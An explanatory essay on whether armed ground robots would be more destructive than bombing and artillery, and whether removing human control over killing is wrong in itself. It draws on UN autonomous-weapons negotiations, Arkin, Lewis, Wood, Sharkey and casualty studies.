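# Ground robots compared with bombing and artillery, and whether losing human control over killing is wrong in itself

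## What the two questions ask

An army can attack fighters inside a building by dropping a bomb on it. The blast kills or injures anyone close enough, fighter or not, and may bring the building down. Some armies can now send in an armed robot instead, a small tracked or wheeled vehicle that carries a machine gun or explosives while its crew stays out of range. The robot has to get through the door and along the corridor, and either a soldier watching a screen or the robot's own software must select whom it fires at.

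People who argue about armed ground robots usually have two questions in mind and often treat them as one. The first is whether the robots would kill and destroy more than bombing and artillery have. The second is whether it is wrong to hand the decision to kill to a machine, even if no more people die. A person can answer yes to one and no to the other. Someone may expect robots to do far less damage than bombs and still hold that a machine should never decide who dies. Others may see nothing special in a machine's decision and fear robots only because armies could afford so many of them.

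### How a weapon arrives and who picks its target

A ground robot is an uncrewed land vehicle or walking machine that carries a weapon or explosives, whether soldiers drive it remotely or it drives itself. Bombardment is attack from a distance with explosives, by aircraft, missile or artillery. Short-range drones fall somewhere between the two. They are small aircraft, usually flown near the front line by an operator watching live video. They deliver explosives as a shell does, but often chase a single person or vehicle.

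Those terms don't specify who picks the target. A remotely operated weapon has no one aboard, and a distant human operator chooses what it attacks. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, says in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the weapon's users therefore probably will not know who or what it will hit, or when and where.

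Diplomats have spent years working on the wording of a definition in the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target with no operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. In September 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the amended wording in a session, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. He said the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for. He also said that soldiers who pick out a particular enemy formation for attack have determined the targets themselves, whereas a weapon given a class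 of targets and left to find members of that class is doing the selecting.

This definition covers some old, simple devices. *What are LAWS?*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, lists landmines among weapons with autonomous functions, because a mine's own trigger sets it off, and adds that such weapons need no artificial intelligence. It also describes loitering munitions, flying bombs that circle an area until an operator or their own sensors find a target. The same type of munition can therefore be remotely operated or autonomous, depending on how it finds its target.

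Most armed ground robots now in use appear to be remotely operated. *Росія не зняла заперечень* ("Russia did not withdraw its objections"), from the Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine, notes that ground robots so far carry out their missions under operators' control. This is only one line in a news story, but it fits what others report about drones. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, an explainer from early 2026, found humans still involved at some point in the use of every weapon it considered. With the Bumblebee, a drone flown in Ukraine, a person selects the target and the drone can then finish the attack by itself. Campaigners say that drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few places, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, but such drones have not been widely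 deployed. Outsiders often cannot check how much a human was involved in an attack, because public information may not reveal it.

A robot's destructiveness and its autonomy are separate. A remotely driven robot whose operator shoots a roomful of civilians is highly destructive but not autonomous. A missile-defence system that detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself is autonomous, and it may never kill anyone. The record of today's robots, such as those fighting in Ukraine, can therefore provide a good deal of evidence about what robots do to people and buildings, but rather little about what happens when software picks the targets.

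Autonomy is also a matter of degree, and so is human control. Control here means a person's ability to decide, foresee and stop what a weapon attacks, and someone can have some of these abilities without the others. The person who picks the Bumblebee's target has decided what it attacks, whether or not anyone can still call the drone off. The expert group's December draft would have states preserve control partly by limiting the types of target, how long and over what area the weapon operates, and how many attacks it may make on its own, and by requiring a way to switch it off in time. Under such rules, a commander might not know which tank the weapon will hit but would know that it will hit tanks in a particular valley before nightfall.

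### Three measures of destructiveness

"More destructive" can mean at least three things: more deaths per attack, a larger civilian share among the dead, or more deaths and damage over a whole war. Which of two weapons is more destructive can depend on the measure used. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an army could fight the same war with either bombs or robots.

| | Bombs | Robots |
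|---|---|---|
| Attacks over the war | 20 | 300 |
| Deaths per attack | 10 | 2 |
| Civilian share of the dead | 50% | 20% |
| Total deaths | 200 | 600 |
| Civilian deaths | 100 | 120 |

In the example, the robots kill fewer people per attack than the bombs do, and a smaller share of the dead are civilians. But they kill three times as many people over the war, and more civilians, because the army attacks more often with them. A bombing kills ten people, five of them civilians on average, while a robot attack kills two people, with an average of 0.4 civilians. The robots therefore cause more deaths in total once the army makes more than five robot attacks for every bombing it would otherwise have carried out, and more civilian deaths once it makes more than twelve and a half.

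A war fought with robots can be worse for the people in it and still do less damage to the town. Twenty bombs might wreck twenty buildings, while three hundred robot raids might leave most walls standing. The civilian share of deaths can also be higher with robots. A bomb on an isolated barracks may kill forty soldiers and no one else, while a robot in a crowded block of flats may kill three people, two of them residents.

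Anyone who says robots would be more or less destructive than bombs therefore needs to say by which measure. Figures for a single attack are the easiest to picture, but they leave out the number of attacks, which determined the result in the table.

### What the rules of war require

International humanitarian law, the rules that govern fighting, already applies to both robots and bombs. Three of its rules come up often in this debate. Distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions in attack require the attacker to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as checking who is there or choosing another moment.

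In the earlier building example, six fighters are on the ground floor and a family is upstairs. Under distinction, the attacker may aim at the fighters but never at the family. Under proportionality, the military value of killing those six must be enough to justify the danger to the family. Precautions might mean waiting until the family has left, or using a weapon that will not reach the upper floor.

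The law does not require armies to choose the method that kills the fewest people overall. The proportionality rule applies to one attack at a time and depends on what the attacker expected, so each of the three hundred robot raids in the table could be lawful while the war as a whole became deadlier. The GGE on LAWS draft says that legal obligations fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines", and that no one can transfer responsibility to a machine. If a robot shoots a child, the robot has not broken the law, but someone who built, sent or commanded it may have.

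### Holding the deaths fixed

Testing whether losing human control is wrong in itself requires comparing two cases with the same casualties. In both, a ground robot enters the building and kills four fighters and one civilian in the same way. In the first case, an operator watches the video and decides on every shot. In the second, the robot's software decides. If something is wrong with the second case that is not wrong with the first, the death toll cannot explain it. An independent objection is one that still holds when the number and kind of people killed are the same with and without human control.

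Many familiar complaints fail the test. The complaint that software mistakes farmers for soldiers is serious, but it concerns who gets killed, so it disappears once the two versions kill the same people. Other claims might pass, such as that a machine's decision insults the dignity of the person it kills, or that it opens a responsibility gap, a wrongful killing for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

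The test must equalise expected deaths as well as actual ones, because a much riskier method can happen to turn out well. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has still done something dangerous. The test must also count later deaths. Someone might accept that the software did no worse in this building but fear that weapons of this kind will make wars easier to start or will spread to criminal gangs. That is a safeguard argument: human control matters because it prevents later harm, not for its own sake. The argument still applies if the test equalises only the five deaths in the building, but it no longer applies once the test equalises all the deaths that follow from the choice of weapon.

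### Where the diplomacy stands

States negotiate about autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. On 4 September 2026 its expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument but left open whether that instrument would be binding. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought in "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The only record of that meeting is an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

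In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. The vote was 163 to five, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Support was similar the year before, when the full Assembly passed its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions.

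Such votes do not bind the CCW. Its review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on the 21st and reached a compromise that gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, according to A News, a Turkish broadcaster. The conference gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

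The ICRC regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict, bans those that target people, and restricts the rest. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would limit the remaining weapons to attacking things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon finds it, whereas a tank is still a military object. The ICRC also finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not seriously risk unlawful killing, including the killing of fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender. Those reasons are largely about who would die, but the ICRC also holds that life-and-death decisions should never pass to machines, in a statement quoted by Mint's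 *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. That sounds like an independent objection. The ICRC doesn't need to separate the two, since both lead it to the same treaty.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty and formally proposed opening negotiations. Roughly 100 states supported binding rules on a short timetable, according to Khaama Press, citing Reuters. Austria had argued in September that another round of discussion would not settle any of the open points. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" since 2018.

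The states on the other side differ in their positions. The United States asked in September for several more years of expert work on how existing law applies. Türkiye said that the group's text should never become the basis of a binding instrument, and that its references to human control do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, also lists South Korea, Japan, Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, although France had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. Russia's delegate was the bluntest, seeing no convincing argument for new prohibitions, wanting each state to choose its own forms of human control, and claiming that autonomous weapons have large advantages that could reduce harm. If that last claim is true, it counts against the ICRC's fears about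 unlawful killing, but it counts against Guterres's word "repugnant" only if he is repelled by the number of deaths.

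## The view that ground robots would do less harm than bombs and shells

Others have argued more carefully than Russia's delegate that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2016) expects in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* that they will make wars less bad for both fighters and civilians. Larry Lewis, a former State Department adviser who has spent years studying how armies kill civilians by mistake, thinks software could prevent some of those mistakes. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, says today's guided weapons are far better than the area bombing of the Second World War.

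None of the four directly compares a bomb with a ground robot. Arkin compares robots with soldiers, and Horowitz compares guided weapons with unguided ones. Lewis's example of a safer weapon is a ground-launched munition that deactivates itself if it doesn't detect its target. He prefers it to air bombardment in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Slashdot's *Killer Robots Reconsidered* quotes at length. Still, the four arguments together make a fairly strong case that a robot could clear a building with fewer deaths than a bomb. The case depends on several separate mechanisms, some much better supported by evidence than others.

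### A smaller explosion

A 2,000-pound bomb contains about 430 kg of explosive. Suppose a ground robot carries a 30 kg charge instead. In open air, the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive's mass. The bomb has about 14 times as much explosive, so it reaches the same pressure at

$$\left(\frac{430}{30}\right)^{1/3} \approx 2.4$$

times the distance. Area grows with the square of distance, so the bomb affects about six times the area. If the robot's charge produces some dangerous pressure out to 10 metres, it covers about 310 square metres. The bomb produces that pressure out to about 24 metres and covers about 1,850.

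A robot's charge contains about a fourteenth as much explosive as the bomb and covers about a sixth as much ground. This reduction in area depends on the army using one robot where it would have used one bomb. Six robot charges, far enough apart not to overlap, cover about as much ground as the bomb, and fourteen, which together contain about as much explosive as the bomb, cover 2.4 times as much. An army that divided its explosive among robots could therefore do more blast damage than before.

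The calculation leaves out fragments. Explosive makes up less than half of the bomb's weight. Most of the rest is steel casing, and the explosion throws pieces of it well beyond the distance at which the blast pressure would kill. A robot's thin-cased charge throws fewer fragments, unless someone packs it with metal. The cube-root rule also applies to explosions in open air. Inside a building, the walls reflect and confine the blast, and 30 kg of explosive next to a load-bearing column may bring down the floors above. A robot armed only with a machine gun produces no blast, although its bullets can go through thin walls.

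Some field evidence supports using smaller weapons, though it comes from human snipers rather than robots. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan placed snipers in key positions beforehand so that troops would need artillery and bombs less. It also put more effort into learning what normal civilian activity looked like. *Redefining Human Control*, Lewis's study for the research organisation CNA (2018), reports that the civilian casualties the force caused fell over time, without apparent harm to its missions or its own troops. The force changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from lighter weapons.

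Horowitz describes a much bigger change in an interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He says that hitting a single compound by the old methods would have taken tens of thousands of pounds of bombs from a couple of dozen aircraft. Schneider guesses that tens of thousands of people would have died, compared with 50 or 100 in a recent strike. Even if that guess is far too high, better aim has clearly made some attacks much less deadly. But a modern air force already has guided bombs, and a comparison with the 1940s can't show that a robot would improve on those.

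### No life of its own to protect

Arkin's first reason for optimism is that a robot can delay firing until its target is identified, whereas a soldier who waits may be killed. If the robot's sensors can't show who is in a room, a commander can let it hold fire, or send it forward and accept its loss. Müller quotes Joseph Dyer's remark that armed robots "can fire second". The robot can also move closer for a better look, which few commanders could fairly ask of a soldier, and it can abandon the attack at any time before it fires.

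Lewis's CNA study describes an incident where this might have mattered a lot. In May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar, Afghanistan, saw people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. One seemed to have a weapon slung over her back. Insurgents had attacked the post every day for a week, so the soldiers expected another attack, and their commander approved firing in self-defence. The people on the ridge were girls gathering grass with sickles. The US attack killed one and wounded four, all aged 6 to 17. An expendable robot could have gone across to look, if it could manage the slope, and nobody would have had to fire unless someone fired at it.

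Misidentification of this kind led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. Soldiers also misidentify their own side, and friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties during the major combat in Iraq in 2003. Arkin thinks that people under stress fit new information to what they already believe, and he cites the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He thinks a machine need not have that weakness.

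Drones are close to a test of the mechanism, because their crews sit far from danger with good cameras and plenty of time. CNA, citing Lewis's earlier research, reports that the rate of civilian casualty incidents in Afghanistan was ten times higher for drones than for crewed aircraft. Lewis blames the complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, and cautions that the figure belongs to one period and one setting.

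The attack in Uruzgan in February 2010 fits his explanation. A Predator drone watched a small convoy for about three and a half hours. Imagery analysts told the drone's crew that children were present, but the ground troops who had to decide on the attack never learned of it. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties, stopping only when the pilots saw brightly coloured clothes of the kind Afghan women wear. The drone's crew were in no danger, but they were trying to protect a Special Forces team that seemed to be. Ground robots will often be in the same position, because the soldiers behind them will have lives to protect even though the robots don't. Those soldiers may not want a robot to wait for the enemy to fire first.

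### No anger or revenge

Arkin also expects robots to commit fewer deliberate crimes, since they don't lose friends or want revenge. His evidence about soldiers includes a US Army mental health survey from Iraq. The survey team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in August and September 2006, and the resulting report also drew on interviews with commanders and on focus groups, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. It was the first survey in its series to ask about battlefield ethics. The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, gives these figures from it:

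| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
| Admitted damaging or destroying property unnecessarily | about 10% | about 10% |
| Admitted harming a non-combatant unnecessarily | 4% | 7% |

Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically as those with low levels. Angry soldiers were seven times more likely to use unnecessary violence against non-combatants. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, troops who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a non-combatant.

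These figures are grim, but they have less to do with killing than Arkin's argument requires. According to Sara Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, the army defined mistreatment as stealing from non-combatants, damaging their property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking them, which doesn't cover shooting anyone. The answers are also self-reported, and heavy combat could have caused both the anger and the violence. The army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, said that the troops with these thoughts had not acted on them, which is hard to reconcile with the tenth who admitted mistreatment or unnecessary damage.

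Lewis's work suggests that anger explains only part of the problem. He analysed more than 1,000 incidents in which civilians died and found two general kinds of mistake: troops missed signs that civilians were present, or mistook civilians for fighters. A robot can make both kinds of mistake even though it doesn't feel anger.

Robots that lack anger also lack compassion. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls a letter from Human Rights Watch warning that robots would lack the compassion that can stop soldiers from killing civilians. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges objections like this one, which rest on what machines lack by not being human. Clearly, compassion restrains some soldiers and anger drives others to violence, but the survey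 can't show which effect is larger. Killing on a large scale also doesn't require anger. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz, begins with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who felt immense guilt over his fairly minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima.

### Arkin's ethical governor

A robot without anger still needs some way of refusing an unlawful attack. Arkin's answer is an "ethical governor", a piece of software between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. In outline, the design from his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* works like this:

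1. The robot's control software proposes firing at a target.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission information into statements it can check, such as "this person is an enemy fighter" or "this building is a hospital".
3. It compares those statements with prohibitions that programmers have taken from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If the attack breaks even one prohibition, the governor blocks it.
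4. It checks whether the robot's orders actually require the attack. If they don't, the robot holds fire, even though nothing forbids the shot.
5. It estimates the harm to civilians and property from each available weapon and firing position, and looks for the least harmful option that would still work. If every option would do too much harm for the target's military value, it blocks the attack.
6. If the attack passes all these checks, the governor lets the weapon fire.

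In the example of the building with six fighters on the ground floor and a family upstairs, suppose the robot has orders to attack the fighters. If its sensors have detected the family, the governor should reject an explosive charge and might allow rifle fire from the doorway. If the sensors have missed the family, the governor may approve the charge, because it has no statement about a family to check. The governor's decisions can be no more reliable than the information in step 2, which is where Lewis's incidents went wrong.

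Arkin calls his work "baby-steps" and says that his laboratory tested a prototype only in simulation. He thinks robots could outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily". He opposed an immediate ban but supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

Even a governor that applied the law perfectly might not protect civilians well. Lewis's CNA study compares the problem to that of early self-driving cars, which obeyed the traffic rules but couldn't anticipate bad driving by others. A 2015 analysis found that these cars were five times more likely to crash than ordinary cars, although they were never at fault. In Lewis's account, the attack in Kunar was a mistake and not a war crime, so a rule against war crimes would not have saved the girl.

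### A record of what the robot saw and did

Robots can store what their sensors detected and what orders they received. Müller thinks such records would help courts convict war criminals and would discourage crimes, as he says cameras already do with police officers. Arkin would also have robots watch the soldiers beside them and report violations.

The benefit is plausible but depends on who holds the records. An army that wants to hide a killing can classify or delete the video. Müller's recommendations include a requirement to collect data, so he isn't assuming that armies would do it unprompted. A soldier's helmet camera can provide much of the same evidence, and a remotely operated robot can record as much as an autonomous one.

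### Fighters, civilians and surrender

The case is weakest where the robot has to judge people, as its main advocates admit. In 2016, Müller wrote that building machines to recognise tanks or submarines was fairly feasible, but he expected telling individual fighters from civilians to remain very difficult for some time. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but when Horowitz, speaking to Schneider, describes what such software can now do, his example is a weapon that looks for Russian tanks.

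A tank can be recognised by its shape, but a fighter without a uniform may look exactly like a farmer and may differ only in what he is about to do. In February 2010, soon after a firefight, US snipers in Afghanistan shot a man who had climbed out of a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon. Afghan police alongside them realised that he was a local farmer. Better cameras might have identified the object in his hand, but they could not have supplied the police's local knowledge. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on "meaningful human certification" of weapons, argues that autonomous weapons cannot yet handle such uncertain encounters.

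Machines also make mistakes. In April 2003 a Patriot air-defence system in Iraq classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. Its operator switched the launchers to their operating mode without examining the track, and seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot. Lewis considers air defence one of the easier settings for autonomous weapons because civilians are rarely present. He would use them first in such settings and move to harder ones only as armies learn. Blocks of flats would be among the last, though a ground robot would have its greatest advantage over a bomb there.

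Recognising people who are out of the fight, because they have surrendered or are wounded, is harder still, and Arkin lists it among the "profound technological challenges" that remain. Someone may raise his hands, wave a shirt, or lie wounded beside a rifle he can no longer lift, and others pretend to surrender. Soldiers make mistakes about this too, but they can shout an order and watch what happens, and an operator watching through a robot's camera can do some of that. A robot that fired on people with their hands raised would be far worse than a decent soldier, but no worse in this respect than a bomb, since nobody can surrender to a bomb already in the air.

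### Robot against bomb, or robot against soldier

The case for a robot therefore depends a lot on what the army would have used instead. Its smaller explosion is an advantage over a bomb, but not over a soldier with a rifle, who causes no large explosion either. Its lack of fear and anger is an advantage mainly over the soldier. An advocate can't add these advantages together, because the army wouldn't have sent both a bomb and a soldier to do the same job.

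A robot with a rifle, even one with mediocre judgement, has a good chance of killing fewer people than a large bomb dropped on an occupied building. Compared with careful infantry, an autonomous robot can be exposed to more fire but has much poorer judgement. Soldiers' conduct can also improve. In a study by Christopher Warner and colleagues, described in MDedge's *Iraqi Civilians Hit Hard by Suicide Bombs*, an army ethics course improved soldiers' own reports of how they treated non-combatants and made them more willing to report misconduct.

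Most of a ground robot's advantages over a bomb don't require autonomy. A remotely driven robot can carry the same small weapon, go just as close and wait just as long as an autonomous one. Autonomy adds speed, removes the operator's emotions and keeps the weapon working when jamming cuts the radio link. The argument for ground robots is therefore much stronger than the argument for letting their software choose whom to shoot.

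Horowitz finds the ethical objections unpersuasive if an autonomous weapon hits its target more reliably than "the 18-year-old on their fifth cigarette" and a human remains accountable. If robots proved safer for civilians, Arkin thinks armies might have a moral duty to use them, and Lewis thinks the legal duty to take precautions might require it. These arguments all depend on the robots being safer, and Lewis wants states to compare the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons. Those rates would show which weapon is safer in a single attack, but not which would do less harm over a whole war. Müller accepts that his claim that the robots are good news depends on their not making wars much more likely.

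### Why a robot would need to kill at all

Nathan Wood accepts everything Arkin's side claims for robots, but concludes that building autonomous robots to kill would be wrong and probably illegal. He argues that to win a battle, an army has to put enemy soldiers out of action, which doesn't always mean killing them. A robot that aims better than any soldier and loses little by being hit could shoot at the legs, and if it can win that way, killing is unnecessary. The laws of war already forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding bullets, says that disabling men is enough. Wood quotes the engineer John Canning's dream of a machine that takes a soldier's rifle, saws it in half and hands back the pieces. When killing did seem necessary, the robot would have to ask a human.

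The best reply is that wounding a man often doesn't stop him from fighting. With a bullet through his knee, he can still fire a rifle, call in mortars or set off an explosive vest. Even if the robot is expendable, he could kill hostages in the next room or soldiers outside. Wood accepts that leg wounds can also be fatal, especially where there is no doctor. If shooting to kill protects people better or wins the fight faster, the killing isn't unnecessary. Wood says he has no direct response to this. He argues instead that states must show that shooting to kill has these advantages before they deploy robots that do it. He also expects non-lethal robots to cause fewer deaths on average, even if their caution sometimes gets a civilian or a friendly soldier killed.

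The reply refutes the rule that robots must never shoot to kill, but it doesn't justify shooting to kill by default. Suppose a robot meets one fighter in an empty corridor, with nobody else in range. Anyone who has argued that the robot can risk letting him fire first needs to explain why it can't also risk wounding him or waiting. The same question arises for a remotely operated robot, because its operator is just as safe, and an unnecessary killing is still unnecessary if a human approves it. Wood's argument applies much less to robots that carry explosives, because nobody can aim a 30 kg charge so that it only wounds.

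## The view that ground robots could do more harm

A robot sent into a building in place of a bomb may well kill fewer people and leave the building standing. But robots could still make the war deadlier, because armies could also use them where they would not have dropped a bomb. The World Economic Forum's *What if* (2015) similarly argues that assuming autonomous weapons will kill only where soldiers would have killed is like assuming armies use cruise missiles only where they once used spears.

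Bombing is imprecise, which limits what an attacker can do with it. Cellars protect people from it, it eventually stops, and it destroys things the attacker may want to keep. Ground robots are more precise and could get around these limits in four ways. One person might launch many robots (scale), and the robots could search shelters (reach), hold an area for days (persistence) and kill one category of people while sparing the buildings (selection). Scale depends on the robots being largely autonomous. The other three could work with a human operator, though often less well.

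### Scale

The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) calls autonomous weapons "scalable", meaning that an army can do more damage just by having more of them. It points out that a million Kalashnikovs can kill a huge number of people, but only if a million soldiers carry them. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a campaign page, claims that one person could in theory activate hundreds or even thousands of these weapons.

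In *Killing Made Easy*, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey describes US military plans from the 2000s for a single soldier to start a large robot attack from the ground and the air. One soldier can't remotely operate several robots alone, so Sharkey concludes that the plans required autonomy. Without it, a thousand robots could need a thousand drivers, although the drivers would be much safer than infantry.

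The argument assumes that a shortage of people limits killing today, and that nothing else will limit it once robots replace soldiers. For ground robots, both assumptions are weaker than they seem. A bomber with a small crew can already kill hundreds of people, so a shortage of soldiers limits killing with rifles much more than it limits bombardment. Ground robots would also still need people to transport, charge, load and repair them.

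Bullets are also cheap already. Bogosian, a former artilleryman who opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, wrote about these weapons on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people debate how to do the most good. A reader who commented that insect-sized drones would make killing cheap got the reply, "You can already kill someone for a quarter." The reader responded that the main cost of killing someone with a bullet is labour.

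Sharkey cites an estimate that over 50,000 bullets were fired in Vietnam for every soldier killed. At 25 cents each, those bullets would cost $12,500 per death, not counting the soldiers' pay. Troops fire many of those bullets to keep the enemy's heads down rather than to kill. Against unarmed people at close range, the ammunition may cost only about 25 cents per death. Killing them then mostly requires people willing to do it, and ground forces carrying out massacres have often found such people.

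### Distance and the reluctance to kill

Sharkey thinks armies have fewer willing fighters than they would like, because soldiers fear dying and many are reluctant to kill. The US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall interviewed infantrymen after battles in the Second World War and claimed that only 15 to 20 per cent of riflemen were able or willing to fire. Sharkey acknowledges that critics have attacked Marshall's methods, but he thinks evidence from other battles supports the general finding. At Wissembourg in 1870, French troops fired 48,000 rounds at Germans advancing across open fields and hit 404 of them. Of the 27,574 muskets recovered from the battlefield at Gettysburg, 90 per cent were still loaded, some several times over.

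Sharkey expects robots to make killing easier because distance helps people overcome their fear and their reluctance to kill. Robot operators can't be shot by the people they attack and don't have to face them.

Hit rates and loaded muskets are weak evidence of reluctance to kill, because frightened men shoot badly and a musket's owner may have died before he could fire it. Bomber and howitzer crews are also already far from their victims. A robot's operator may see much more than they do, through a camera a few metres from the victim. Sharkey himself mentions reports of a new kind of battle stress among drone crews, who can fight a war and go home for dinner on the same day. Distance could therefore help explain why robots might kill more than infantry do, but it would explain why they might kill more than bombs do only if an army used them for close-range killing that bombs can't do and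 soldiers won't.

Bogosian (2019) argues in *On AI weapons* that, because a robot replaces the infantryman and has no psychology, we should compare a commander who sends soldiers with one who sends robots, which people usually fail to do. He finds the two commanders about equally distant from the killing. He is probably right about that, but the commander who sends soldiers also needs their cooperation, which they sometimes refuse.

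### Reach

Shelter is a large part of why people survive shelling, and a ground robot can follow them inside. One US unit improvised an armed ground robot by loading Claymore anti-personnel mines onto a MARCbot, a small four-wheeled robot that soldiers used to look for explosives under cars. The soldiers went looking for insurgents waiting in alleys to ambush them, and when they found some, they set off a mine. According to Sharkey, this was the first time a ground robot wounded or killed anyone.

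He also compares robots with the BLU-108, a munition that descends by parachute and releases four small warheads that detect hot objects such as vehicles. It covers a radius of 820 feet (250 metres), whereas a mobile robot can keep going until its fuel or battery runs out.

A made-up example shows how precision could raise the death toll. Suppose 1,000 people live in a district. Shelling kills 20 of them, and the other 980 survive in cellars, spread evenly. Robots then search 30% of the cellars and kill all 294 people inside. They could do this without missing a shot or damaging a wall.

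Those 294 deaths would happen only if the attacker wanted to kill everyone in the cellars. An army that obeyed the rule of distinction would attack only the fighters it found there, but the robots would still add those fighters to the death toll.

Cellars are also difficult for ground robots. A wheeled or tracked robot may not get past a steel door, rubble or a steep staircase, and concrete and soil weaken its operator's radio signal. In 2007 the US Army sent three armed robots called SWORDS to Iraq, at a reported $200,000 each. Special forces joked that the robot should be called the "Taliban Re-supply Vehicle", because fighters could hide until it had passed, tip it over and take its gun. SWORDS apparently never saw action, so it's unknown whether fighters could have done this, but a robot that can't stop people from getting behind it isn't much use for clearing cellars.

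### Persistence

People under shelling use the pauses to fetch water, bury the dead or leave. A robot watching the only well could make those pauses useless. It might fire only once, because people who know it is there may stay inside until they run out of water. Most of that harm would not show up in a count of deaths per attack.

A ground robot has an advantage over a small drone because it can park, while a drone uses power just to stay in the air. Suppose a robot has a 5 kilowatt-hour battery. If driving uses 1,000 watts, the battery lasts five hours. If the robot parks and its camera and computer use 50 watts, the battery lasts 100 hours, or just over four days. These numbers are illustrative, but parking will save a lot of power in any robot that uses far more power to drive than to run its camera and computer.

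A parked robot is also an easy target for anyone with a mortar or rocket launcher. Fighters may destroy it within an hour of finding it, but civilians have no such weapons and can only wait. A robot that stays in place could therefore do the most harm to the people least able to fight back.

Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, also suggests that an army could confine robots to a "kill box", a defined area for attacks, and have lawyers treat the operation like a bombing mission. A bombing mission is usually over quickly, so what the commander knew about the area may still be true when the bombs land. If a robot stays for four days, families may return while it is still there.

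### Selection

*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* (Aguirre, 2020) sets out the case of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against these weapons. Aguirre says a weapon could select people by ethnic group, language, clothing, uniform or individual identity. He thinks the ability to choose victims would help attackers overcome the moral qualms that might otherwise discourage mass killing. Attackers could also take a city with its buildings and economy largely intact, which would make these weapons more useful than nuclear bombs for seizing territory.

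Software's difficulty in telling fighters from civilians is a serious obstacle to robots obeying the law, but it gives civilians little protection from an attacker who doesn't care about the difference. The technology could be good enough for a massacre long before it is good enough for lawful fighting. An army trying to fight lawfully has to be right about nearly everyone it shoots, while an attacker who wants to kill all the men in a district can tolerate software that gets one person in five wrong. "Any adult outdoors" is also much easier to program than "any fighter who hasn't surrendered".

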